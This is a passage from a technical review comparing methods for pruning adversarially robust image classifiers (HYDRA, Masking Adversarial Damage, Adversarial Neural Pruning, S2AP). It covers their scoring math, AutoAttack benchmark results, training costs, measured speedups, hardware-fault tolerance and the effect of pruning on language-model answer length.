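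In the toy classifier, the multipliers 1 and 20 can serve as the weights, with a mask that keeps only the one with the higher score. The scores start in proportion to the size of the weights, at 0.09 for A and 1.73 for B, so the mask keeps B at first. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step lowers B's score by 0.18 and raises A's by 0.09, so A replaces B after seven steps.

The starting scores strongly affect robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, using 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts. With 90% of the weights removed, HYDRA reached 49.5% and magnitude pruning 47.7%, but HYDRA with random starting scores reached only about 45%. With 99% removed, HYDRA reached 41.7%, magnitude pruning 34.1%, and HYDRA with random starting scores about 36.5%. So HYDRA works best when it starts from the weights' magnitudes and corrects the ranking they give. The starting scores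 act partly like a prior, because they favour large weights until training on the data changes the ranking, but the objective doesn't specify how strong that preference should be.

Sehwag and colleagues also isolated the effect of the loss on the mask. They took a VGG-16 trained only on clean images, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and removed half of its weights using scores trained on the adversarial loss. Without further training, the remaining network had 43.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a full network trained adversarially. In the opposite experiment, a mask trained on the clean loss raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 82.7% to 94.1%.

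Those two results are better evidence that which parts are worth keeping depends on the loss than the experiments on Adversarial Neural Pruning, where the weights changed along with the mask. But they concern individual weights, and a unit mask might not achieve anything similar, because a mask over millions of weights has far more possible settings than one over a few thousand units.

### Masking Adversarial Damage: scores from curvature

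*Masking Adversarial Damage* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) builds on an older way of estimating what a weight contributes. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so a small change $\Delta w$ to the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta w^\top H\,\Delta w$, where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature. Setting weight $j$ to zero while holding the others fixed raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 w_j^2 H_{jj}$.

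They argue that this doesn't carry over directly to attacked images, because even an adversarially trained network is far from a minimum on many of them. For each training image, their method therefore does the following:

1. It computes an attacked version with PGD.
2. It finds a mask $m^*$, with entries between 0 and 1, that makes the loss on this attacked image as small as possible.
3. It takes $\Delta w = -w\odot(1-m^*)$ and computes the score

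$$\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H\,\Delta w \;\approx\; L_{\text{adv}}(w) - L_{\text{adv}}(w\odot m^*).$$

The method then splits this total among the weights, averages over the images and removes the weights with the lowest scores.

The right-hand side of the formula is the loss of the full network minus the loss of the masked one, so it measures the improvement that the mask brings, although it looks like an estimate of how much the loss would rise after removing weights. A weight that the mask leaves at 1 on every image has $\Delta w_j = 0$ and gets a score of zero, however useful it is. The method can also keep a harmful weight, because a weight that the mask switches off for doing harm can get a high score.

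The method fails on the original toy classifier. The best mask for the attacked input keeps A and switches off B, which gives A a score of zero and B a positive score, so the method would prune A.

Lee, Kim and Ro read the score as sensitivity, meaning how easily a weight changes predictions on attacked images. They want to keep high-scoring weights so that later adversarial training can use them. The method also starts from an adversarially trained network, which should no longer contain a weight as harmful as B's. They report that the mask search works poorly on ordinary networks.

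Their ablation on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 gives the score some support. The unpruned network had 45.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 45.1% when the lowest-scoring weights were removed first, 39.7% when weights were removed at random, and 38.7% when the highest-scoring weights were removed first. At 99%, the figures were 35.0%, 28.4% and 30.1%, so removing the highest-scoring weights first left accuracy slightly higher than random removal did. The score seems to contain information about which weights matter, but its ranking isn't reliable throughout.

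The full matrix $H$ is too large to store. For a convolutional layer, Lee, Kim and Ro approximate it with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs, $A$, and one for the gradients at its outputs, $Z$. They keep only the diagonal of $Z$, so filter $i$ has its own block, $Z_{ii}A$. Its total score is

$$\frac{Z_{ii}}{2}\,\Delta w_i^\top A\,\Delta w_i.$$

This accounts for correlations between weights in the same filter, which Adv-BNN's independent Gaussians ignore, but not for correlations between filters. It also ranks whole units with no extra computation, although the paper prunes only single weights.

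### The link to a Laplace approximation

In the Laplace approximation that Dhahri and colleagues used, moving $\Delta w$ away from the Gaussian's peak lowers the log posterior density by $\tfrac12\Delta w^\top P\,\Delta w$, where the precision matrix $P$ combines the curvature of the summed loss with the prior precision. With a flat prior, this decrease equals the quadratic formula above multiplied by the number of training images.

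For a single weight, the estimated increase in loss is half the squared signal-to-noise ratio. A weight of 0.2 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.05 has a ratio of 4, so removing it raises the loss by about 8 nats if all other weights stay fixed. If the weight has a correlation of 0.9 with another weight that is free to adjust, its variance is 5.3 times larger and removing it raises the loss by only about 1.5 nats. Optimal brain surgeon, an older method, uses this second estimate.

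So curvature scores and Gaussian posteriors share the same mathematics, and someone could use the curvature of the adversarial loss in Dhahri and colleagues' clean-loss score. An ordinary Laplace score measures how improbable zero is under a Gaussian centered on the trained weights. Masking Adversarial Damage instead centers the Gaussian on the masked network that does best on one attacked image, and its score reflects how improbable the trained weights are under that Gaussian.

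That peak is different for every image, so the average score does not come from any single posterior. The formula has no prior precision either. Lee, Kim and Ro use the Bayesian term "maximum a posteriori estimates" for the trained weights, but they never compute a distribution over weights or masks.

### What the keep probability adds

A HYDRA score has no meaningful scale. Multiplying every score in a layer by ten doesn't change the mask, and a large gap between two scores doesn't indicate much greater certainty about one weight than the other. A keep probability does have a scale, since the prior and β determine how much a unit must reduce the loss, in nats, to reach 0.9. The scores in Masking Adversarial Damage are also in nats, but they are averages with no margin of error. Their spread across images would be easy to compute and might show which weights matter only for a few images.

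This extra information may not help much in practice. Adversarial Neural Pruning uses its keep probabilities only to apply a threshold, and nearly all of them should end up close to 0 or 1. The randomness of the mask during training probably matters more.

The three methods also differ in how they set the number of weights or units to keep. HYDRA, like connectivity sampling, needs this number, $k$, in advance because the loss depends on which weights are kept, so changing $k$ means training the scores again. Masking Adversarial Damage computes its scores once and can then prune to any level. In Adversarial Neural Pruning, the number follows from the prior and β. The result shows how much one can remove before performance suffers, at least relative to the chosen penalty, but reaching an exact size, such as 10% of the units, takes trial and error.

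HYDRA also removes the same share of weights from every layer, to keep pruning from concentrating on the layers with the most weights. A beta-Bernoulli mask sets each layer's size automatically, and on CIFAR-100 it pruned some layers of VGG-16 far more than others.

As published, none of the three methods uses a separate clean loss in its ranking. HYDRA is easy to change in this respect because its scores can be trained with any loss, including a mixed loss or TRADES. Ranking by both clean and adversarial loss therefore doesn't require a posterior.

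### The benchmark

To compare pruning methods fairly, researchers have to attack all the pruned networks in the same way. Piras and colleagues did this in their survey of more than 50 papers. They classify 26 methods by when and how they prune. Fifteen prune after training, six before and five during. Eleven use some kind of importance score, including HYDRA and Masking Adversarial Damage. Only one, Bayesian connectivity sampling, has a Bayesian criterion. Adversarial Neural Pruning isn't in the classification.

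The survey tests networks with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximize different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and the fourth tries random square patches and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. According to the survey's text, nine of the 26 methods had been tested with AutoAttack before, although its table marks ten. Those earlier papers often ran AutoAttack on only a few of their networks and used PGD for the rest.

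Piras and colleagues retested the methods whose code they could get to work, limiting adversarial perturbations to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They left out connectivity sampling because they could not fix the bugs in its code or extend it to the networks they had chosen. The benchmark therefore has no robust accuracy for any Bayesian method.

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the retest gave these robust accuracies:

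| | Before pruning | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 42.8% | 43.8% | 42.6% | 35.6% |
| Masking Adversarial Damage | 40.3% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 25.9% |
| HARP | 45.1% | 42.8% | 41.2% | 42.0% |
| FlyingBird | – | 44.0% | 44.5% | 40.5% |
| Magnitude | – | 35.5% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| Magnitude with LAMP | – | 40.1% | 37.8% | 33.1% |

HARP learns scores as HYDRA does, but also learns how much to remove from each layer. FlyingBird prunes small weights during adversarial training and regrows connections where the gradient is large. They were the only methods to stay above 40% with 99% of the weights removed, and Piras and colleagues suppose this is because both find a good sparsity for each layer.

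The two magnitude rows support that explanation. LAMP is a rule that sets how many weights each layer keeps, and it takes little compute. Adding it to magnitude pruning raised robust accuracy by 4.6 to 5.6 points on VGG-16 and by 2.4 to 6.9 points on ResNet-18. With LAMP, magnitude pruning beat Masking Adversarial Damage in five of the six combinations of network and sparsity. HYDRA was still ahead in all six, so a learned score can be worth the effort even with a poor distribution over layers.

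Compared with what the original papers reported for VGG-16, the retest figures are lower throughout:

| | Weights removed | Original figure | Original attack | Retest with AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 90% | 49.5% | PGD | 43.8% | 5.7 |
| HYDRA | 95% | 44.8% | AutoAttack | 42.6% | 2.2 |
| HYDRA | 99% | 41.7% | PGD | 35.6% | 6.1 |
| Masking Adversarial Damage | 90% | 45.1% | AutoAttack | 39.8% | 5.3 |
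| Masking Adversarial Damage | 99% | 35.0% | AutoAttack | 25.9% | 9.1 |
| FlyingBird | 90% | 48.5% | PGD | 44.0% | 4.5 |

Some of these drops have causes other than exaggeration in the original papers. The PGD figures were bound to fall under a stronger attack. HYDRA's original training also used 500,000 extra images, which Piras and colleagues left out to make the comparison fair. At 95% sparsity, where both figures come from AutoAttack, the missing images are probably the main reason for the 2.2-point drop.

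Masking Adversarial Damage is a different case, because its original figures already came from AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues say they could not reproduce its CIFAR-10 results, falling about 5 points short, and they invite its authors to supply the original networks. Most of the gap at 90% sparsity existed before pruning. Their unpruned VGG-16 had a robust accuracy of 40.3%, compared with 45.9% in the original paper. Pruning 90% of the weights then lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points in the retest and 0.8 points in the original, so the retest is weak evidence against the score at that level. At 99%, the method did badly in both, losing 14.4 points in the retest and 10.9 in the original.

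The different starting points affect the whole comparison. On ResNet-18 with 90% of the weights removed, HARP reached 45.4%, HYDRA 43.3% and Masking Adversarial Damage 41.1%, but HARP started from a better network. Pruning lowered their scores by 4.1, 3.6 and 2.4 points respectively, so ranking the methods by smallest drop reverses the order. With 99% of the weights removed, HARP's advantage is too large for its starting network to explain. A fair test of the rankings would give every method the same network to prune.

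The ranking of methods also depends on the attack limit. Piras and colleagues plotted robust accuracy over a range of limits for the three best methods on CIFAR-10. HARP was the most robust at small limits, FlyingBird typically in a narrow range around 8, and HYDRA at larger limits. Ranking methods at a single limit can therefore mislead. The same is presumably true of ranking units, since the limit determines which units an attacker can exploit.

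### S2AP and the stability of masks

Methods such as HYDRA turn continuous scores into yes-or-no decisions, so a tiny change in scores near the cutoff can swap one weight for another. The toy classifier shows how a mask can keep changing. Once A has replaced B, nothing in the network depends on $x_2$, so the attacker has no reason to alter it. B would then look useful, so its score rises faster than A's. Six steps later B returns, the attack exploits it again, and A replaces it after one more step. In a real network, other weights use the same pixels, so the effect should be weaker.

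Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to make the choice less sensitive to such changes. They look for scores that still give a low loss after the worst small disturbance $z$:

$$\min_s\;\max_{\|z_\ell\|\le\gamma\|s_\ell\|}\;L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta\odot M(s+z,k)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, and $\gamma$ is between 0.001 and 0.0075. Each training step shifts the scores slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and removes the shift after the update. This procedure is added to existing methods, mainly HARP and HYDRA.

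On CIFAR-10, S2AP raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average and 1.3 at most. Many of the individual gains are within the spread between runs, but their consistency makes a small real effect likely. On ImageNet the gains were between 1 and 4 points. The results on SVHN were erratic. For one network pruned with HYDRA, S2AP raised robust accuracy by 11.2 points at 99% sparsity but lowered it by 5.1 points at 95%.

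S2AP also changes the training after pruning, where it disturbs the remaining weights in a similar way. Part of the final gain could come from that. The robust accuracy of the masks before this last stage is better evidence about the ranking:

| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 99% removed | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 24.2% | 36.4% | 20.5% | 29.7% |
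| After further training | 41.4% | 42.0% | 33.2% | 34.1% |

S2AP found much better masks here, with leads of 12 and 9 points before further training. That training reduced both leads to less than one point, even though S2AP had its own version of it. If the remaining weights can adapt, two masks of very different quality can reach almost the same robust accuracy, so the final robust accuracy is a poor measure of which mask was better.

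To measure stability, Piras, Zhao and colleagues counted how many mask entries differed from the first mask as training went on. With S2AP, fewer entries changed on ResNet-18 and a wider ResNet. On VGG-16, the original methods were often more stable, particularly at lower sparsity. S2AP still improved robust accuracy in every VGG-16 comparison on CIFAR-10, so stability can't fully explain the improvement.

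The measure also doesn't test whether runs with different random seeds would keep the same weights. It compares later masks from a single run with an early mask that still depends heavily on weight magnitude, so a search could score well by hardly moving from a poor start. Stability across seeds matters most for a ranking, and it is closer to what a posterior is supposed to describe. If two weights are interchangeable, a good posterior would assign both some probability of being kept, while a score-based mask picks one.

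The gains from S2AP are small compared with the differences between test setups. At 90% sparsity on ResNet-18, HARP without S2AP had a robust accuracy of 49.5% in the S2AP paper but 45.4% in the earlier benchmark. At 99% sparsity, it had 42.2% in the S2AP paper and 45.5% in the benchmark. Both tests used AutoAttack with the same limit, and several of the same researchers ran them.

### Where Bayesian unit rankings would fit in

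The benchmark has no result for any Bayesian method, so it can't show whether a posterior ranks units better than a plain score. A working version of connectivity sampling would not have shown this either, because that method selects single connections and gives no ranking.

Only four methods in the benchmark remove whole units, in this case filters. The best of them on VGG-16 was TwinRep, which writes each weight as a product of two numbers, trains both and prunes by magnitude. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.8% with 75% of the filters removed and 42.1% with 90% removed. Adversarial Neural Pruning had 56.2% under PGD with 76.5% of units removed, but the two results can't be compared directly because its test used a weaker attack and a slightly smaller perturbation limit.

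The smaller limit raised the method's accuracy by about 1 point, judging by how quickly accuracy fell as the limit grew. In Lee, Kim and Ro's experiments, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of VGG-16 by 4 to 7 points more than PGD did. On these assumptions, Adversarial Neural Pruning would have an accuracy of roughly 48% to 51% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.1% for the best unpruned VGG-16 in the benchmark. Either the method is unusually good, or AutoAttack would lower its accuracy more than that of networks trained without random masks.

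Pruning units without a posterior can also raise robust accuracy. Piras, Zhao and colleagues removed whole channels from VGG-16 until a quarter of the arithmetic was left. Robust accuracy rose from 45.1% in the full network to 47.4% with HARP and 47.0% with HYDRA, both without S2AP. Further training after pruning may explain some of the gain. In HYDRA's original experiments, removing half of the filters, which also cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter, lowered robust accuracy from 51% to 38.0%. The contrast is another sign that training and the way pruning is distributed over layers can matter more than the score.

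To find out what the posterior adds, one would apply Adversarial Neural Pruning and a version of HYDRA with one score per filter to the same adversarially trained VGG-16. Both methods would have to keep the same number of units in each layer, because layer sizes alone can change accuracy by several points. The masks should then be tested with AutoAttack before and after further training, since that training can hide most of the difference between them.

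## What the methods cost to train, tune and run

Ranking units by adversarial loss takes a lot of compute, mainly because training has to generate new attacks for every batch of images. Learning the mask adds very little to this.

### Counting the passes

Training compute can be measured in passes, where one pass runs a batch of images forward through the network and computes gradients backward. Ordinary training takes one pass per batch. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Adversarial Neural Pruning takes 12 passes per batch. Ten are for the 10 PGD steps, and two are for the update, one on the attacked images and one on the clean images. The update uses both sets because the distortion penalty compares the units' outputs on them.

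Madaan and colleagues run this for 200 epochs (an epoch is one run through the whole training set) after 200 epochs of ordinary pretraining. Compared with 200 epochs of ordinary training, the cost is

$$\frac{200\times 1 + 200\times 12}{200\times 1} = 13.$$

With their batch size of 64, this comes to about 2 million passes on CIFAR-10. MNIST needs 20 PGD steps, so the costs there are higher:

| Cost relative to 200 epochs of ordinary training | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
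|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | 12 | 22 |
| Adversarial training from a pretrained network | 13 | 23 |
| Adversarial Neural Pruning, one run | 13 | 23 |
| Adversarial Neural Pruning, five values of β | 61 | 111 |

Madaan and colleagues claim that their method adds almost no computation, which is about right compared with adversarial training. On CIFAR, the method takes 8% more passes than adversarial training from scratch, all of them from pretraining. It takes no more passes than adversarial training from a pretrained network, which is also the fairer baseline for robustness. But it takes 13 times as much computation as training an ordinary classifier.

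The 8% figure assumes that the baseline also trains on both clean and attacked images, as the ICML paper indicates. If the baseline used only attacked images, it would take 11 passes per batch, and the difference would be 18%. The total of 13 passes assumes that one backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the mask. If the code runs a separate pass for the mask, the total rises to 14. A PGD step needs the gradient only for the image, so software that skips the weight gradients saves roughly a third of the work in each of those passes, which would bring the total down to about 10.

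Training probably doesn't get faster as the masks on units approach zero. The network still computes those units until they are deleted, and Adversarial Neural Pruning deletes units only at the end.

HYDRA and Masking Adversarial Damage start from an adversarially trained network, which takes more computation than the ordinary pretraining. On the same schedule, adversarial pretraining would take 12 units instead of 1, before any scoring or further training. Some other methods prune and retrain in several rounds, which adds more computation. Piras and colleagues report that studies comparing one round with several found negligible differences, so the extra rounds don't seem worth the added computation.

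### Extra parameters

The mask has two parameters per unit, $a$ and $b$. The VGG-16 that Madaan and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 has 5,248 masked units, so the mask adds 10,496 parameters, or 0.07%, to a network with about 15 million weights. Folding each surviving unit's mean keep probability into the next layer's weights removes all of these parameters after training.

Adv-BNN needs a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. For the same VGG-16, this adds about 15 million parameters, some 1,400 times as many as the mask adds. Liu and colleagues say that total training time does not increase much over adversarial training. This is plausible because both methods use the same number of passes, and drawing 15 million random numbers takes little computation compared with the billions of multiplications in a pass. The claim would no longer hold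 if training used the stronger attack that averages over draws, because a 10-step PGD attack with 40 draws per step would take 400 passes per batch.

Adv-BNN's bigger computational burden comes when it classifies images, because it averages over 10 to 20 draws of the weights and each draw needs its own forward pass. Madaan and colleagues list Adv-BNN as needing only twice the operations of an ordinary network, which is too low if it averages over draws as its inventors recommend. At 10 draws, it would need about 24 times as many operations as the pruned CIFAR-10 network.

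### Finding the settings

Because β sets the number of surviving units only indirectly, reaching a particular network size can take several full training runs. Madaan and colleagues tried β values of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for VGG-16, and 1, 4, 8, 10 and 12 for LeNet-5. Even if the five VGG-16 runs share one pretrained network, together they take 61 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The strength of the distortion penalty, λ, also needs tuning. In the code that Madaan and colleagues published, λ is 1,000 times as large for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10, although the network, the attack and the image size are the same. A value that works on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the value needed on another. Trying just the three published values of λ with each of the five values of β would take 15 runs and, in total, 181 times as much computation as ordinary training.

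Once the mask is in place, the penalty adds only 0.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so leaving it out would be sensible there. This would remove λ from the search and the clean pass from each batch.

### What pruning saves

Madaan and colleagues report three measures of the savings. Memory is the space for storing the hidden layers' feature maps, as a share of the original. Operations are the arithmetic needed to classify one image. The last column gives the share of units removed:

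| Adversarial Neural Pruning with distortion penalty | Memory, share of original | Operations | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 6.81% | 10.57 times fewer | 84.16% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 12.27% | 2.41 times fewer | 76.53% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 16.74% | 2.02 times fewer | 66.80% |

Pruning on the clean loss gives almost the same reductions on CIFAR-10, with 2.34 times fewer operations and 75.92% of units removed. So in these experiments, training the mask on attacked images didn't require a larger network.

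On CIFAR-100, removing three quarters of the units only about halves the number of operations, because most of the removed units are in later layers, where each one requires few operations. The first four convolutional layers keep 372 of their 384 filters. These layers process the largest feature maps and account for about 62% of the remaining operations. The published layer sizes give a 2.15-fold reduction in operations, close to the reported 2.02-fold.

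The KL penalty is the same for every unit, even though removing some units saves much more computation than removing others. Removing one filter from the second layer of the full VGG-16 saves about 885,000 multiplications per image, while removing one from the twelfth saves about 37,000. Scaling the penalty by the number of operations saved would make the mask favor removing the units that save the most. Lee and colleagues already raised the penalty on early layers by hand in one of their networks, so this would be a small change.

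The memory figures are harder to accept. On CIFAR-100, the first two layers produce nearly half of the feature-map memory and keep 124 of their 128 filters. Counting all layers, the pruned network would still need 82% of the original feature-map memory, compared with the reported 16.74%. On MNIST, the same calculation gives 35%, compared with 6.81%. The published CIFAR-100 layer sizes leave about 11% of the weights, so the reported figure may describe weights or a mixture of weights and feature maps. The operation counts aren't fully consistent either, since the MNIST layer sizes imply a 6.7-fold reduction instead of the reported 10.57-fold.

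If the layer sizes are correct, pruning greatly reduces the storage the CIFAR-100 network needs but hardly reduces the memory it uses while running. A program can discard each feature map once the next layer has used it, so peak memory depends on the largest layers, which pruning barely shrinks.

### Removing units or scattered weights

ADMM, the non-Bayesian baseline, removes individual weights. In the ICML paper, it removes 80% of them on MNIST, 75% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on CIFAR-100, although the code page gives 75% for CIFAR-100. Madaan and colleagues report that it saves no memory or operations.

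Removing whole inputs and outputs from a layer saves time on an ordinary processor, but setting scattered weights to zero may not. Take a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. Removing half of each leaves a 256 × 256 matrix, which has a quarter of the weights and takes a quarter of the multiplications. Setting 75% of the weights to zero at scattered positions also leaves a quarter of them, but the matrix is still 512 × 512, and a standard program multiplies by all the zeros. A program that skips the zeros has to store and look up the position of every remaining weight, which can take longer than the multiplications it avoids.

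Piras and colleagues note that dedicated hardware can use scattered zeros. Removing single weights usually preserves accuracy better than structured pruning at the same sparsity. Someone who only wants a smaller file can compress the zeros, a reduction that Madaan and colleagues' memory measure doesn't count.

The comparison with ADMM is also somewhat unfair because, according to Piras and colleagues, the robust version of ADMM can prune whole structures such as filters too. A baseline pruned this way would also have saved memory and operations, and comparing the Bayesian mask with it would have shown whether the mask saves more at the same robust accuracy.

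### Measured running times

Madaan and colleagues count operations but don't report how long their networks take to run. Other work on structured pruning shows how far the two can differ. *One-Cycle Structured Pruning via Stability-Driven Subnetwork Search* (2025) gives times on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small low-power computer, averaged over 200 runs. The networks had no adversarial training:

| | Operations removed | Speedup expected from operations | Measured speedup |
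|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 67% | 3.03 times | 2.45 times |
| VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 | 89% | about 8.5 times | 4.22 times |

Both results fit a simple model in which 12% to 14% of the original running time doesn't depend on the number of operations. Under that model, the CIFAR-10 network from Adversarial Neural Pruning, with 2.41 times fewer operations, would run about twice as fast on the same board. This is a rough estimate because it assumes the fixed share is the same for a different network.

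The time saved by pruning also depends on the processor. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) finds that structured pruning gives only a limited speedup on GPUs, even when the number of channels in each layer stays a multiple of 32 to suit the hardware. A GPU does many calculations at once, so a smaller layer may leave part of it idle. The study also finds that compact networks lose accuracy quickly when pruned aggressively, which limits how much time pruning can save on them.

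Since operation counts predict running time imperfectly, it may be better to include the hardware in the pruning decision. *ARMOR* (2026) tests this on networks that identify targets in radar images, comparing channel pruning based only on an importance score with pruning that also uses a model of the hardware's running time. Across three architectures, the networks pruned with the hardware model were almost always more robust at the same running time, and the gap was especially large under heavy pruning. The networks weren't trained further after pruning, so the difference comes from which channels each approach removed. The method isn't Bayesian, but keep probabilities could also take running time into account if each unit's KL penalty reflected it.

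### Faults in the hardware

Small devices can also have defective memory cells. A common defect, the stuck-at-zero fault, permanently fixes a weight at zero. This has the same effect as a mask of 0, except that the affected weight is random and nobody retrains the network afterwards.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated such faults in a small network with three convolutional layers, trained on MNIST. They removed the smallest weights, retrained, and then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero. Their adversarial training gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight. The table shows means and standard deviations over five runs, with 40-step PGD and a limit of 0.3:

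| Weights pruned | PGD, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% ± 0.9 | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 40% | 91.3% ± 1.3 | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 80% | 89.6% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

Without faults, even heavy pruning hardly changed robust accuracy. With 80% of the remaining weights faulty, every network's accuracy was close to chance. At fault rates in between, the networks with 40% and 60% of their weights pruned did best on average. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults. But the unpruned network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs, so its mean is uncertain by about 14 points either way, and an effect of pruning in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

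They also found that adversarially trained networks lost clean accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, with a noticeable gap beyond 20% faults. They hypothesize that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes to a position that faults easily disturb. Their results fit this explanation but do not prove it. If the finding holds on real chips, anyone who uses adversarial training for a small device should test for faults as well as attacks.

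The study used magnitude pruning, so it doesn't show how a Bayesian mask would behave. Training with random masks might help, since the network learns to work with some units missing, but the benefit would probably be small. Surviving units tend to have keep probabilities well above 0.9, so training rarely removes close to 40% of them at once.

### Larger networks

Madaan and colleagues tested Adversarial Neural Pruning only on LeNet-5 and VGG-16, with images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. They did not test it on ImageNet or on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The largest test of Adv-BNN used a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes and 18,073 training images, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The benchmark by Piras and colleagues, which covers mostly non-Bayesian methods, also mainly uses small networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Researchers have applied Bayesian pruning to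 larger models, including the 1.3-billion-parameter language model described earlier, but that work used the clean loss.

A larger dataset would require tuning β again. The full ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, 26 times as many as CIFAR-10, so β would have to be about 51 to match the penalty per image that β = 2 gives on CIFAR-10. Each trial would also take far more compute, because every batch would still need a full PGD attack, but on a larger network with larger images.

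Even a correct operation count can mislead about a language model's running time, because the model does more work when it writes a longer answer, whereas an image classifier does the same work for every image. In *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026), structured pruning of 7% lengthened Qwen3.5's average answer on a reading test from 29 to 61 characters. Its running time rose by a factor of 2.2 on a GPU, almost entirely because of the longer answers, and from 0.78 to 1.19 seconds per question on a CPU. Gemma did not slow down on the GPU, but only because its answers after pruning were nearly empty. These models had no adversarial training, but the same problem could affect any pruned language model, so a fair test would measure both time per complete answer and answer quality.
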